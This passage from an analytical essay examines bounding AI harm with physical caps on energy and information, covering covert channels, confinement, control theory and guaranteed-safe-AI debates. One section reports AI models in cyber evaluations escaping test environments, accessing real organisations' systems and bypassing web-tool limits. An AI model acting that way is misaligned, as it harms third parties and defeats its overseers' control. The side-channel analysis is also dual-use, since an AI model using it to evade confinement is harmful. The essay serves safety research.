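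1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A low error rate per action can still add up to a high overall risk. If the chance p that a choice causes a loss is one in 100,000, a planner that makes 24 choices a day has about an 8 per cent chance of causing a loss within a year. With a hundred copies, the chance that at least one causes a loss in that year is above 99.9 per cent.

Shu and Wei also offer a theorem about keeping people in charge. It requires that AI systems never have authority over irreversible decisions, never directly control critical resources such as weapons or large computing clusters, and never expand their own powers faster than a fixed rate without approval. These rules are reasonable, but the theorem is weaker than it looks, because a limit on the rate of growth still allows unlimited growth over time. The proof also assumes that people can list the irreversible decisions in advance. The chemists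 wouldn't have listed switching on a hotplate, even though it is irreversible in a room full of flammable vapour.

### When the surroundings limit amplification

Amplification has a limit if the surroundings meet certain conditions, and engineers can check some of these without predicting the planner's actions.

The most direct way to limit the effect is to keep stores of energy small. If a laboratory holds 10 millilitres of ethanol instead of a litre, burning it releases at most about 210,000 joules, whatever ignites it. That would still be a fire, but a much smaller one. An inspector needs only an upper limit on what is in the room, though a forgotten bottle would make that limit wrong.

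A cap can also prevent a release if it stays below the trigger's threshold. Suppose the flask stands behind a 5-centimetre lip, and lifting it over takes 0.49 joules. An arm that can deliver only 0.3 joules in total can't get it over by any path, provided the flask starts at rest and nothing else supplies energy. But a 100-gram bottle falling from one metre above the flask gains almost 1 joule, so an arm that can tip the bottle might use it to knock the flask off. The threshold therefore has to exceed the arm's budget plus the energy of everything the arm could release first.

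When nobody can calculate a threshold, engineers can test for one. Maxwell noted that the conditions under which gun-cotton explodes were far from well known. Chemists ran long trials to find a kind that had never exploded in given circumstances, even with small irregularities in manufacture and storage. They didn't try to predict when a batch would explode by itself. Such trials guard against accidents better than they guard against a planner that searches for untested circumstances.

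If the surroundings are stable, their response may have a finite gain, meaning that the effect is at most some fixed number g times the input. In a chain of such responses the gains multiply, so three stages with a gain of 10 can turn a disturbance of 0.01 degrees into one of 10 degrees, but no more. A chain whose length has no limit needs a stronger condition. If each event sets off m further events on average, the expected total, including the first event, is

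1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

when m is less than 1. A rumour that each hearer passes on to 0.8 new people on average reaches five people. At 0.99 it reaches 100, and at 1 or above the formula gives no limit, so the rumour may spread until it runs out of people. The planner chooses the message, so m has to stay below 1 for the most contagious message it can send, which may be far more contagious than an ordinary one.

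People are the hardest part of the surroundings to bound. Maxwell thought that more complex beings have more unstable points, and that humans therefore have more than any simpler organism. He also thought that people's conduct is often predictable, in crowds or when someone's character is settled. Amodei and colleagues, however, wrote that systems that only make recommendations, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential for harm, while people may be unable to correct a machine that acts directly. Their view is reasonable when people check the advice before following it, but much less so when they follow it automatically.

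Firm limits on what people do with a message can bound its effect without any theory of psychology. Suppose the chemists never make more than one gram of a compound the planner names, and destroy it before making the next. If the compound is as powerful as TNT, the gram can release about 4,200 joules by exploding, however many bits the planner used to choose it. This bound holds only if the chemists keep to the limit whatever the planner tells them, and keep the gram away from the ethanol. It also covers only explosions, and a gram of a potent poison could still kill everyone in the building.

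## Can the limits be enforced when the boundary itself is imperfectly known?

Caps on energy and bits hold only if the boundary has no side channels, which are paths the meter doesn't measure. Engineers can overlook a side channel just as they can omit any other variable from a model. Physical caps still narrow the search for omissions, because to trust the meter, engineers need to know every path across the boundary but not what lies beyond it.

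A missed crossing weakens a bit budget much more than an energy budget. If u joules get past the meter, the energy balance becomes

D ≤ E + u + A,

so each missed joule adds one joule to the bound. If s bits get past the meter on a k-bit message line, the counting bound becomes

P(harm with the planner) ≤ 2^(k+s) × P(harm with random output),

so each missed bit doubles it. If random output on the message line and the side channel together has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm, a 10-bit budget stops ruling anything out once 20 more bits leak.

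### What engineers have to establish

Designers need a complete list of power sources. Besides the motors' supply, the arm may hold energy in springs, capacitors, compressed air or its own raised weight. The computer that runs the planner is also a source, and it is easy to forget. If it draws 500 watts, it puts 1.8 million joules of heat into the room every hour, or 360,000 times the arm's 5-joule budget. That heat is probably harmless because it is so spread out, but the energy balance must include it to be correct.

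Enforcing the limits also requires a list of ports, and a meter for energy may miss information, or the reverse. A power cable delivers energy, but small changes in the current also carry information about what the computer is doing. Some network cables supply tens of watts in addition to carrying messages.

The meter has to be accurate over the whole task, because small errors add up. A power sensor that reads 0.01 watts too low misses 36 joules in an hour, about seven times the budget. Engineers can subtract the worst-case error from the budget when it is small enough, but here they would have to shorten the task or buy a better sensor.

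The planner must also have no influence over the meter. If it could halve the constant that an energy tank uses to convert motor current into torque, the motors would deliver 10 joules for every 5 the tank recorded. Intrinsically safe circuits avoid this problem by using a fuse or a resistor.

When the budget runs out, the safe response depends on what the arm is doing. Suppose the tank empties while the arm is carrying the one-kilogram flask across the room at its shelf height of 1.5 metres. If the motors go slack, the flask falls and releases 14.7 joules, almost three times the budget. A brake that locks the joints when power fails would prevent this without drawing on the budget. But if the arm is pinning someone's hand against the bench, locking the joints keeps the hand trapped. Engineers can avoid some of these cases with a reserve, so that the arm picks something up only if the tank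 holds enough energy to put it down again, but they can't avoid all of them without knowing something about the surroundings.

A bit budget can also run out partway through a message. If the planner's message is "heat to 70 °C, and stop if the mixture darkens", cutting it off after the temperature makes it more dangerous by removing the instruction to stop. The planner should therefore send only complete messages from a fixed list, and the list must include "no answer".

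Engineers can make enforcement easier by choosing where to draw the boundary. A boundary close around the arm gives a tight bound on delivered energy, but many cables and hoses may cross it. Suppose they instead draw it around the whole robot and power it from a 100-watt-hour battery with nothing else connected. The robot can then deliver at most 360,000 joules plus whatever it stores elsewhere, even if every meter inside it is wrong. This bound is far looser but much easier to check.

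### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have worried since the 1970s about information leaving a system through unknown channels. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without it passing the data to the program's owner. Such leaks are harder to detect than wrong answers because they usually leave no sign.

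Lampson sorted the exits into three categories:

- Storage channels: the program writes something that an outsider can read, now or later.
- Legitimate channels: the program has to produce some output, such as a bill for its services, and can encode data in it.
- Covert channels: the program affects something that nobody intended for communication, such as how fast the computer runs for other users.

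A program that never calls another program and keeps no memory between jobs can't leak a customer's data. But Lampson considered banning such calls impractical, because programs depend on the operating system. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system, and its designers have to list every channel and block each one. Lampson expected the list to be surprisingly long but finite. He also doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own examples were all the possibilities he could think of.

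Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance what goes into the listed channels. For example, a customer can work out the bill from published prices, so that the program cannot influence it. For covert channels, the operating system has to make the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. This may take substantial resources, so for customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels instead.

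The chemists' problem is easier than Lampson's in one way. Lampson's program has an owner outside who is looking for the data, whereas a leak from the planner does harm only if a person or machine outside reacts to it. But the reaction needn't be deliberate, and a thermostat that responds to the computer's heat would be enough.

### How much leakage was acceptable in 1985?

The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a standard for judging how secure a computer system is, put numbers on Lampson's alternative of limiting the capacity of hidden channels. The standard first appeared in August 1983, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, and the department reissued it in December 1985. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* assesses hidden channels by their bandwidth, the number of bits they can carry per second.

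| Bandwidth | Guideline | Reason | Bits a day at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a system to be called secure | Many computer terminals ran at about this speed | 8.6 million |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Such channels are deeply built into systems, and narrowing them could be very expensive | 86,400 |
| Above 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record use of the channel, wherever possible | Recording doesn't slow the system, and it lets administrators detect and correct serious leaks | 8,640 |

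According to the guideline, removing every channel that carries between 1 and 100 bits per second may make some systems too slow. Administrators can then rely on the records.

These thresholds make sense for large secrets. At 1 bit per second, a file of a million characters takes 93 days to leak, and a one-terabyte AI model would take about 250,000 years. But the thresholds are far too high for a planner with a small bit budget. In the earlier example with a 10-bit message, a side channel at the "acceptable" rate makes the counting bound vacuous after 20 seconds, and one at the recording threshold does so in just over three minutes. A rate of 1 bit per second is 43,200 times Dalrymple's rough figure of 2 bits a day. The laboratory could still copy the general approach of estimating each channel's capacity, reducing it where that is practical and recording the channel's use where it isn't.

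### What noise and fixed timing cost

Timing and power use carry information because they depend on what a computer is doing. Shmatikov's lecture slides on Lampson's paper, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list power consumption as a covert channel and describe timing channels as conveying information by when something happens rather than what happens.

Timing can easily carry more than the message does. Suppose the planner may name its compound at any moment within an hour, and the chemists can tell the time to the second. It then has 3,600 possible moments to choose from, which is worth

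log₂ 3,600 ≈ 11.8 bits,

compared with 10 bits for the name of the compound. If the laboratory releases answers only at four fixed times an hour, the choice of moment carries at most 2 bits. If it releases every answer on the hour, the moment carries nothing. The price is delay, since an answer that took one minute to work out arrives no sooner than one that took 59. The planner might still choose to miss the deadline, so "no answer" adds one more message, making 1,025.

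Noise reduces a channel's capacity without closing it. For noise that follows a bell curve, Shannon's formula for the capacity of each reading is

C = ½·log₂(1 + S/N),

where S is the variance of the signal (its average squared variation) and N is the variance of the noise. Suppose the computer's power draw typically varies by 10 watts with what it is calculating. Adding random variation of about 85 watts makes N roughly 72 times S, which cuts the capacity to 0.01 bits per reading. But somebody who takes 100 independent readings a second could still receive up to 1 bit per second. Lampson had already pointed out that suitable coding can get information through however small the program's effect is, as long as it isn't zero.

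The other option is to keep the power draw constant. A computer that averages 300 watts and peaks at 500 would have to draw 500 watts all the time, wasting 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day. This waste is modest for one laboratory computer but very large for a data centre.

### The circuit that became a radio

Engineers can narrow a channel only if they know it exists, and an automated search may find one they don't know about. *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a computer that designed circuits with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best designs from each round of trials. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal, at 25,000 cycles per second. For each proposed design, a board of programmable switches connected ten transistors, and the computer scored the physical circuit's output. The circuits had none of the capacitors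 that normally set an oscillator's timing.

Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have picked up and amplified radio waves from nearby computers, and these waves were stable enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn a good score. Their aerial was the printed wiring of the switchboard, connected to an open switch.

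Other circuits depended on different parts of the room. Some worked only while the oscilloscope measuring them was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and filtered its mains electricity. These dependencies arose without any intention, because the algorithm kept whatever scored well.

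An energy cap on the radio circuit would have held almost exactly, because the circuit's power came from a known supply and the radio waves added almost none. Even one volt across the open switch, which has a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, delivers at most 10 billionths of a watt. A cap on outgoing bits would also have held on the wire that carried the result to the computer, whatever the circuit had picked up.

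A cap on incoming bits would have missed the radio. The circuit had no sensor whose input could be metered, so engineers using the bound Pₖ ≤ 2ᵏ·P₀ would have set k to zero. Yet a radio signal with a bandwidth of 10,000 cycles per second, and no stronger than the noise, can carry up to 10,000 bits per second. These circuits didn't decode any messages, but information could still reach them by radio. An energy meter on the supply would have measured the joules correctly but missed the disturbances from the soldering iron.

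A software planner has less freedom than these circuits had. Bird and Layzell argue that new sensors arise only when a device's parts have no fixed roles and respond to many kinds of stimulus. Ordinary digital chips push each signal to either high or low, which hides most small physical effects from the software, but not all. Adrian Thompson had earlier evolved a circuit on a commercial digital chip that could tell two tones apart, apparently by using stray electrical effects that conventional designers avoid. Rowhammer also exploits electrical effects, using ordinary software. I would trust a cap on outgoing bits more than one on incoming bits, because engineers can choose which of a machine's signals are received outside it but can't control everything that might affect the machine.

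### A limit on data leaving Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, limits the rate at which data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits preliminary and experimental. They slow theft because the weights are so large. Stealing B bits of weights through connections limited to a total of r bits per second takes at least B/r seconds. For a one-terabyte model, that is 22 hours at 100 million bits per second and 93 days at 1 million. These rates are illustrative, since Anthropic doesn't give its own. It aims to make the limit low enough that its security staff would very probably notice a theft before it finished.

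The limit caps how fast data can be stolen but doesn't restrict what a short message can do. At 1 million bits per second, a one-page recipe of 24,000 bits takes 0.024 seconds to send.

Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says has helped it detect and respond to attacks. This is a practical answer to Lampson's doubt about listing every channel. Engineers who cap the total soon discover any legitimate work they had overlooked, because the cap interferes with it. They won't discover a channel that bypasses the capped connections this way, however, and Anthropic still listed exceptions and bypasses to its security controls among the things it had to reduce. It added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

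The report doesn't say how much the limits slowed other work. It gives the share of employees in security or related roles as 5.2 per cent, but these employees worked on the whole security programme, including more than 100 new controls.

### Test environments with open exits

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of hacking skill that lacked the boundary Anthropic had assumed, and in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that had built the test environments. Neither company knew until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026.

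Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review left out a set of transcripts in which models also turned out to have internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An upper limit on these models' actions that assumed a sealed environment would have been false for months.

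Checking the configuration wouldn't always have been enough. Anthropic had begun its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately enabled internet access, as it usually did for such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables access as standard.

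The repairs interrupted other work. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem. It paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones while it strengthened its defences, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. It also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

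Anthropic built an automatic monitor that blocks an action if a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various configuration mistakes in the company's own test environments, though none of these led to a break-in outside. A monitor like this can catch a boundary crossing that nobody listed, but it doesn't give a sound bound because it has to recognize the attempt.

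On 9 October Anthropic reported a milder set of problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. It also got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages, so a restriction at the port itself failed. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

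*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the cut as covering all of them. In terms of a bit budget, the cut sets the capacity of one port to zero in both directions, and it holds only if the machines are actually offline. It doesn't cover staff use of Claude for ordinary work, during which some of the unintended actions may also have occurred.

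The drawbacks of cutting off web access are harder to quantify. An evaluation that needs the web now has to wait or use stored copies of pages. Stored copies protect the owners of real websites, but they are a poorer test of how a model treats a live form that reaches real people.

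## Can one limit be high enough for the task and low enough for safety?

A cap on energy or bits is useful only if the task needs less than the smallest amount that can cause unacceptable harm. Let N be the least energy, or the fewest bits, with which the planner can do its job. Let S be the smallest amount that could cause such harm in the planner's surroundings. Engineers need a cap c with

N ≤ c < S,

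and no such cap exists unless N is less than S. A pressure sensor in a refinery passes this test, because it can work with circuits too weak to ignite the gas. Many other machines fail it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe the problem for an AI system that maximizes

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. Designers could start with μ so large that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might leave the system idle, and the next might take it straight past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. There may even be no safe setting, if everything useful the system could do has a large impact.

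Gradually raising a limit on joules or bits carries the same danger, but engineers can often calculate N for these quantities before they switch anything on.

### How many bits does it take to balance a pendulum?

Take the weight balanced on a light rod one metre long from the discussion of triggers. Small errors in its position grow in proportion to e^(3.13t), so they double every 0.22 seconds. Suppose a controller knows only that the weight is somewhere in a range 1 centimetre wide. After 0.22 seconds the range is 2 centimetres wide. The controller can push the weight left or right, which shifts the range, but pushing can't make the range narrower. A sensor can, by sending one bit that tells the controller which half of the range the weight is in. The controller therefore needs at least one bit every 0.22 seconds, or

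3.13 / ln 2 ≈ 4.5 bits per second.

This is a simple case of the data-rate theorem. In general, a system has several independent directions in which errors can grow or shrink. If each step multiplies the error in direction i by λᵢ, the controller needs more than

Σ log₂|λᵢ| bits per step,

where the sum covers only the directions in which errors don't shrink. According to Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, the first versions covered systems with one variable, and Tatikonda and Mitter extended the result to many.

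In the flask with the runaway reaction, the excess temperature grows by a factor of 1.05 each minute. Keeping it bounded takes at least log₂ 1.05, or about 0.07, bits of information a minute, which is about 4.2 bits an hour. A flask that loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute needs no bits, because it cools towards room temperature by itself.

Tighter control takes more information. Suppose random disturbances of about 1 degree a minute, following a bell curve, also heat or cool the runaway flask. Kostina and Hassibi give a formula for the least information the controller needs per step,

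log₂ a + ½·log₂[b/(b − σ²)],

where a is the growth factor, σ² is the variance of the disturbances and b is the average squared error. To keep the flask within a typical distance of 10 degrees from its target, the controller needs about 4.7 bits an hour. For 1.4 degrees it needs about 35, and for 1.05 degrees about 107. No amount of information brings the typical error below 1 degree, because the latest disturbance always arrives before the controller can respond to it.

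Someone setting a cap can use such a curve to see where more bits stop helping. In one of Kostina and Hassibi's examples, performance gets much worse below about 1.4 bits per step and hardly improves above 4.3. The curve for a simulated pendulum in *Online variable-length source coding for minimum bitrate LQG control* (2023) has the same shape. The required rate rises steeply near the best possible performance and is modest when looser control is good enough. That simulation took 100 samples a second, so a sensor sending just one bit per sample would use 100 bits per second. A practical design can easily need far more than the theoretical minimum.

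### A pendulum that seemed to break the theorem

Khojasteh, Hedayatpour and Franceschetti (2019), in *Theory and implementation of event-triggered stabilization over digital channels*, tested the theorem on a real pendulum, an 18-centimetre sheet of plywood with two small propellers. A short pendulum falls faster than a long one, and by the theorem this one needed 10.56 bits per second. Yet they kept it upright with messages containing 8.66 bits per second.

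The timing of the messages carried the rest of the information. The sensor sent a message only when the error in the controller's estimate reached a set threshold. The controller could therefore infer the size of the error from a message's arrival, and needed only one bit for its direction. Timing is less informative when messages may arrive late. One-bit messages were enough with delays of up to 6 milliseconds, but each message needed 7 bits with delays of up to 15 milliseconds.

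A meter that counted only message contents would have missed almost 2 bits per second. An engineer relying on the theorem would have wrongly concluded that a planner with an 8.66-bit limit couldn't balance this pendulum.

### How much information do noisy systems need?

The data-rate theorem sets no minimum for a stable system, even one that noise keeps disturbing. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, give a bound that covers such systems too. A controller that holds a system in a steady state needs information at least as fast as the system's entropy would rise if the controller stopped. The argument goes like this:

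1. Without control, noise and instability make the system's state more uncertain, at some rate in bits per second.
2. In a steady state the total uncertainty stays constant, so the controller has to remove uncertainty at the same rate.
3. The controller can only remove as much uncertainty as its corrections reflect information about the state.

Suppose vibration flips a valve between open and shut at random, γ times an hour on average, and the controller has to keep it shut for a fraction ρ of the time. The bound is then

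information rate ≥ (2ρ − 1)·γ·log₂[ρ/(1 − ρ)].

With one flip an hour, keeping the valve shut 70 per cent of the time takes at least 0.49 bits an hour. The minimum rises to 6.5 bits an hour for 99 per cent and 9.9 for 99.9 per cent. It is zero at 50 per cent, because the valve spends half its time shut without any help.

The controller that uses the least information makes some mistakes by design. For the 70 per cent target, it opens a shut valve at a rate of 0.43 times an hour. A controller that never did this would need more information about the valve's position to reach the same target.

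These rates are minimums, and even the best controller sometimes needs more. A cap below the minimum is too low for the task, however clever the planner is. Some useful behaviour needs very little information. Leighton and colleagues cite an estimate that bacteria find their way towards food on about a hundredth of a bit per second.

### Leaving the fast work to a local controller

A planner that balanced the one-metre pendulum itself would have to send at least 4.5 bits per second, or about 390,000 bits a day. It would use up Dalrymple's rough allowance of 2 bits a day in less than half a second. Even holding the runaway flask steady would take about 100 bits a day.

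But the planner doesn't have to balance the pendulum. A small local controller can do that with a fixed program, which engineers can verify completely. If the pendulum stands on a cart, the planner might only choose, once an hour, which of 16 places on the bench the cart moves to. That takes 4 bits an hour, about 1/4,000 of what the balancing takes.

The counting bound treats the local controller as part of the surroundings. The controller's fast corrections don't count towards the planner's bit budget, because the planner doesn't choose them. The planner chooses only among 16 behaviours, and engineers can test each one. This arrangement is safe only if the planner can't rewrite the controller's program or send it signals by another route, and if all 16 destinations are safe.

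A mechanical part can do the same job, so the planner needs no information about the valve. A spring that pushes the valve shut whenever it opens satisfies Leighton and colleagues' bound, because they count the information in the correction regardless of what produces it.

Energy is different, because no local controller can reduce the energy needed to lift something. Counterweights and springs can supply some of it, but their energy then counts as part of the stored energy available in the surroundings.

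### An energy limit for the laboratory

The arm has to lift a one-kilogram flask one metre, which takes 9.8 joules. Engineers would want some margin above that, since very tight energy budgets made robots fail more often in the maze experiments.

The room may contain solvent vapour. In *Explosible Atmosphere due to Spraying Processes*, Yamaguma (2008) measured the lowest spark energy that ignited each of 15 solvent vapours in air. At 25 °C, it was 0.79 millijoules for acetone, 0.58 for methanol and 0.29 for tetrahydrofuran. Lifting the flask takes about 12,400 times as much energy as igniting acetone vapour. If engineers set the arm's total energy budget just below the acetone figure, the arm could lift the flask only 0.08 millimetres.

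The uncertainty in the ignition figures is much smaller than this gap. Earlier literature gives 0.14 thousandths of a joule for methanol, about a quarter of Yamaguma's value, and 0.54 for tetrahydrofuran, almost twice Yamaguma's value. Yamaguma warns that such values depend on the apparatus and are not physical constants. A sound limit would have to use the lowest credible value.

A single cap on the arm's total energy therefore fails the test. An engineer who raised it slowly from zero would pass the ignition energy long before the arm could lift anything, which is the situation Armstrong and Levinstein feared.

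Engineers can do better with separate limits. They can keep the energy in every exposed circuit below what a spark needs to ignite the vapour, seal the motors in housings that contain any explosion, and set a separate limit of 10 joules for lifting. Slow lifting doesn't ignite vapour because it never concentrates the energy in a small volume of gas.

However, the separate caps protect the room only if lifting energy can't turn into a spark. Converting 0.008 per cent of 9.8 joules would be enough to ignite acetone. An arm that slides a plastic tray along a bench could do this by building up static electricity. Yamaguma puts the upper limit for static sparks in ordinary industrial processes at roughly 20 to 30 thousandths of a joule, at least 25 times what acetone needs. Engineers would have to earth the equipment, choose materials that don't hold a charge, and check both.

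They could instead raise S by adding water vapour to the air. In a test chamber at 100 °C, acetone's ignition energy rose above 20 thousandths of a joule when the mixture contained 30 per cent water vapour. At 10 per cent it was only about 1 thousandth of a joule, so the method might suit a sealed vessel but not a room where people work. Heat makes ignition easier. Acetone's ignition energy fell from 0.79 thousandths of a joule at 25 °C to 0.23 at 100 °C, so a hotplate missing from the model could make S less than a third of what the engineers assumed.

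### A bit limit for the laboratory

The 10 bits that the planner needs to choose a compound are also enough to name a dangerous one. A 10-bit answer is therefore safe only if none of the 1,024 compounds is dangerous to make.

The chemists can meet this requirement by removing every compound they can't show to be safe. If 256 remain, the planner needs only 8 bits to choose one, and it can't name any that were removed. They must vet each compound under all the conditions that might arise in the laboratory. Suppose they show that each compound has at most a one-in-a-million chance of starting a fire, averaged over those conditions. A planner that can see the conditions might pick the compound most likely to start a fire in each case, and the 256 chances could add up to about one in 3,900. If every compound's chance is at most one in a million under any conditions, the planner can't raise the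 risk above that.

Firm limits on how much of each compound the chemists make, like the one-gram rule described earlier, can also make an otherwise unsafe list safe.

### The combined certificate

Engineers would probably use physical caps together with a world model, because each covers something the other misses. Let

- p_model be the chance of harm that the world model correctly predicts,
- p_breach be the chance that the planner exceeds a cap, including through a side channel, and
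- p_hidden be the chance that something the model omits or gets wrong causes harm while every cap holds.

Every harmful outcome belongs to at least one of these groups. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

P(harm) ≤ p_model + p_breach + p_hidden.

A proof certificate of the kind described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* bounds p_model, since it holds relative to the world model. Meters, fuses and sealed boundaries keep p_breach low. Neither the certificate nor these physical controls limit p_hidden, and without further information the only upper bound we can justify for p_hidden is 1.

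Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that for each experiment the verifier proves p_model is at most one in 10 million, and that tests of the hardware support the same figure for p_breach. To limit p_hidden, the chemists let the planner pick only from eight compounds they propose themselves. As calculated earlier, a year of hourly experiments without a fire then limits its risk to about 1 in 365 per experiment. The total is

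0.0000001 + 0.0000001 + 0.0027 ≈ 0.0027.

Almost all of it comes from p_hidden, so a better verifier or meter would make no noticeable difference. To bring p_hidden down to one in 10 million with the record alone, the chemists would need about 240 million experiments without a fire, which would take 27,000 years at one an hour.

### What makes hidden harm unlikely?

Engineers can reduce p_hidden much faster if they know something about the surroundings. The table lists some claims that would help.

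| Claim about the surroundings | Effect on hidden harm | What somebody has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the room can release more than 15 joules | With a 10-joule budget, no accident can release more than 25 joules | Everything in the room that stores energy |
| Every dangerous release needs a trigger larger than the cap | The planner can't start one | The weakest trigger, including triggers the arm could set off indirectly |
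| The effects of omitted variables are at most a small fraction of the disturbance | The system stays within a calculable range | An upper limit on that fraction |
| Every message on the list is harmless | No choice of message causes harm | What each message leads to, under all conditions |
| A harmless source rarely causes accidents | With k bits, the planner can raise the risk by a factor of at most 2ᵏ | The source's record, and that conditions haven't changed |

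Each claim again requires some knowledge of the surroundings, which physical caps were supposed to make unnecessary, though it requires less than before. To limit the stored energy, an inspector has to find and weigh the solvent bottles but doesn't have to predict how vapour would drift or which way a flask would fall.

The claims also differ in how easily they fail. One bottle of ethanol makes the 15-joule claim false, and an untested combination of objects can invalidate a threshold. The record of a harmless source covers hazards nobody has thought of, but the calculation shows that it gives only a loose limit.

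The first two claims also deal only with energy, so engineers would have to add others for hazards such as poisons. A list of such claims covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include.

### Are useful sound bounds possible at all?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* but declined to be a co-author, thinks the whole approach promises too much. He called it "risible" to claim that sound bounds can also be informative in such settings, or that people will be able to specify and verify safety properties that matter. He also accused supporters of citing closed, well-understood problems to show that the approach is feasible, then citing the dangers of general AI systems to show that it is important.

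One of his challenges applies closely to the laboratory. He asked what a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory would look like if they had to block dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research.

He offered to back his doubts with a bet of up to $10,000 about a much simpler object than a laboratory, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. He would win if nobody had produced such a design, with at least three working copies, by the end of 2026, and lose if experts had tried and failed to pick the lock by the end of 2027. Another participant agreed to the outline. The discussion also showed that even a lock is hard, because a specification has to define "picking" and somebody may then open the lock in a way the definition leaves out.

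Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to several such criticisms. She expects that many narrow applications could together accomplish a lot, though she doesn't claim that the approach solves every problem.

Ammann also argued that a model can leave out a great deal and still be good enough. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but the engineers represented it with only three extra springs, and the robot still beat most people. As she acknowledged, this falls short of a sound bound because nobody proved a limit on the error. An error that does no damage in table tennis could also matter in a laboratory.

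Her most useful reply is that a guarantee needn't last forever. An operator can run a system for a limited period and shut it down unless the verifier approves the next period. In one design, a simple backup controller is always ready to take over. The verifier only has to prove that over the next two steps the system will stay where the backup can still return it to safety, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. For the laboratory's flask, the verifier might check that the temperature will stay low enough for the cooler to bring it down again. It would still need a correct limit on how fast the flask can heat up.

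Critics raised a separate problem with bounding large neural networks. The usual method passes a range of possible values through each layer, and in large models the ranges become too wide to rule anything out. Omohundro agreed that bounding such networks may not be worth attempting. He would instead have the AI system write a simpler program for the task and prove that it meets the safety requirements. One critic answered that this approach would almost certainly make such systems far too weak to compete.

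Physical caps avoid this problem because they don't depend on what happens inside the network. The bound E + A is sound, and it is also informative in a room with a budget of 10 joules and 15 joules of stored energy. Hatfield-Dodds's criticism applies again when the room contains a litre of ethanol or when the harm is something other than a release of energy. On present evidence, he seems right about open settings and too pessimistic about closed ones that people can prepare in advance.

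### The car that might not drive well

The same disagreement came up over self-driving cars. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, David Manheim suggests letting an unverified AI system drive while a simple, verified program blocks any action that would break certain safety rules. The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal description of how a car should drive to avoid causing accidents. For example, a car near a pedestrian must be able to react, brake and stop at least 50 centimetres away.

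One reader objected that the program would either restrict the car so much that it couldn't drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. A braking calculation shows how this can happen. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time of ρ and a braking deceleration of b, needs a distance of

v·ρ + v²/(2b)

to stop. With a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared on a dry road, a car at 50 kilometres an hour stops in 19 metres. On ice, with a deceleration of 1, it needs 103 metres. If the program can't tell whether there is ice and has to be right in either case, it must hold the car to about 20 kilometres an hour wherever the view is only 19 metres. If it assumes a dry road, the car can drive normally, but the proof is wrong on ice.

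Manheim replied that the rules are mostly simple limits on speed and distance, which a program can check easily. He considers the problem challenging but solvable. He also said that nobody expects human drivers to avoid a pedestrian who leaps out from behind an obstacle. He originally claimed that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong. After another reader pointed to slippery roads and unpredictable pedestrians, he changed the claim to say that such cars wouldn't cause accidents. The new claim is easier to defend but less useful for pedestrian safety, because it still allows accidents that the car didn't cause.

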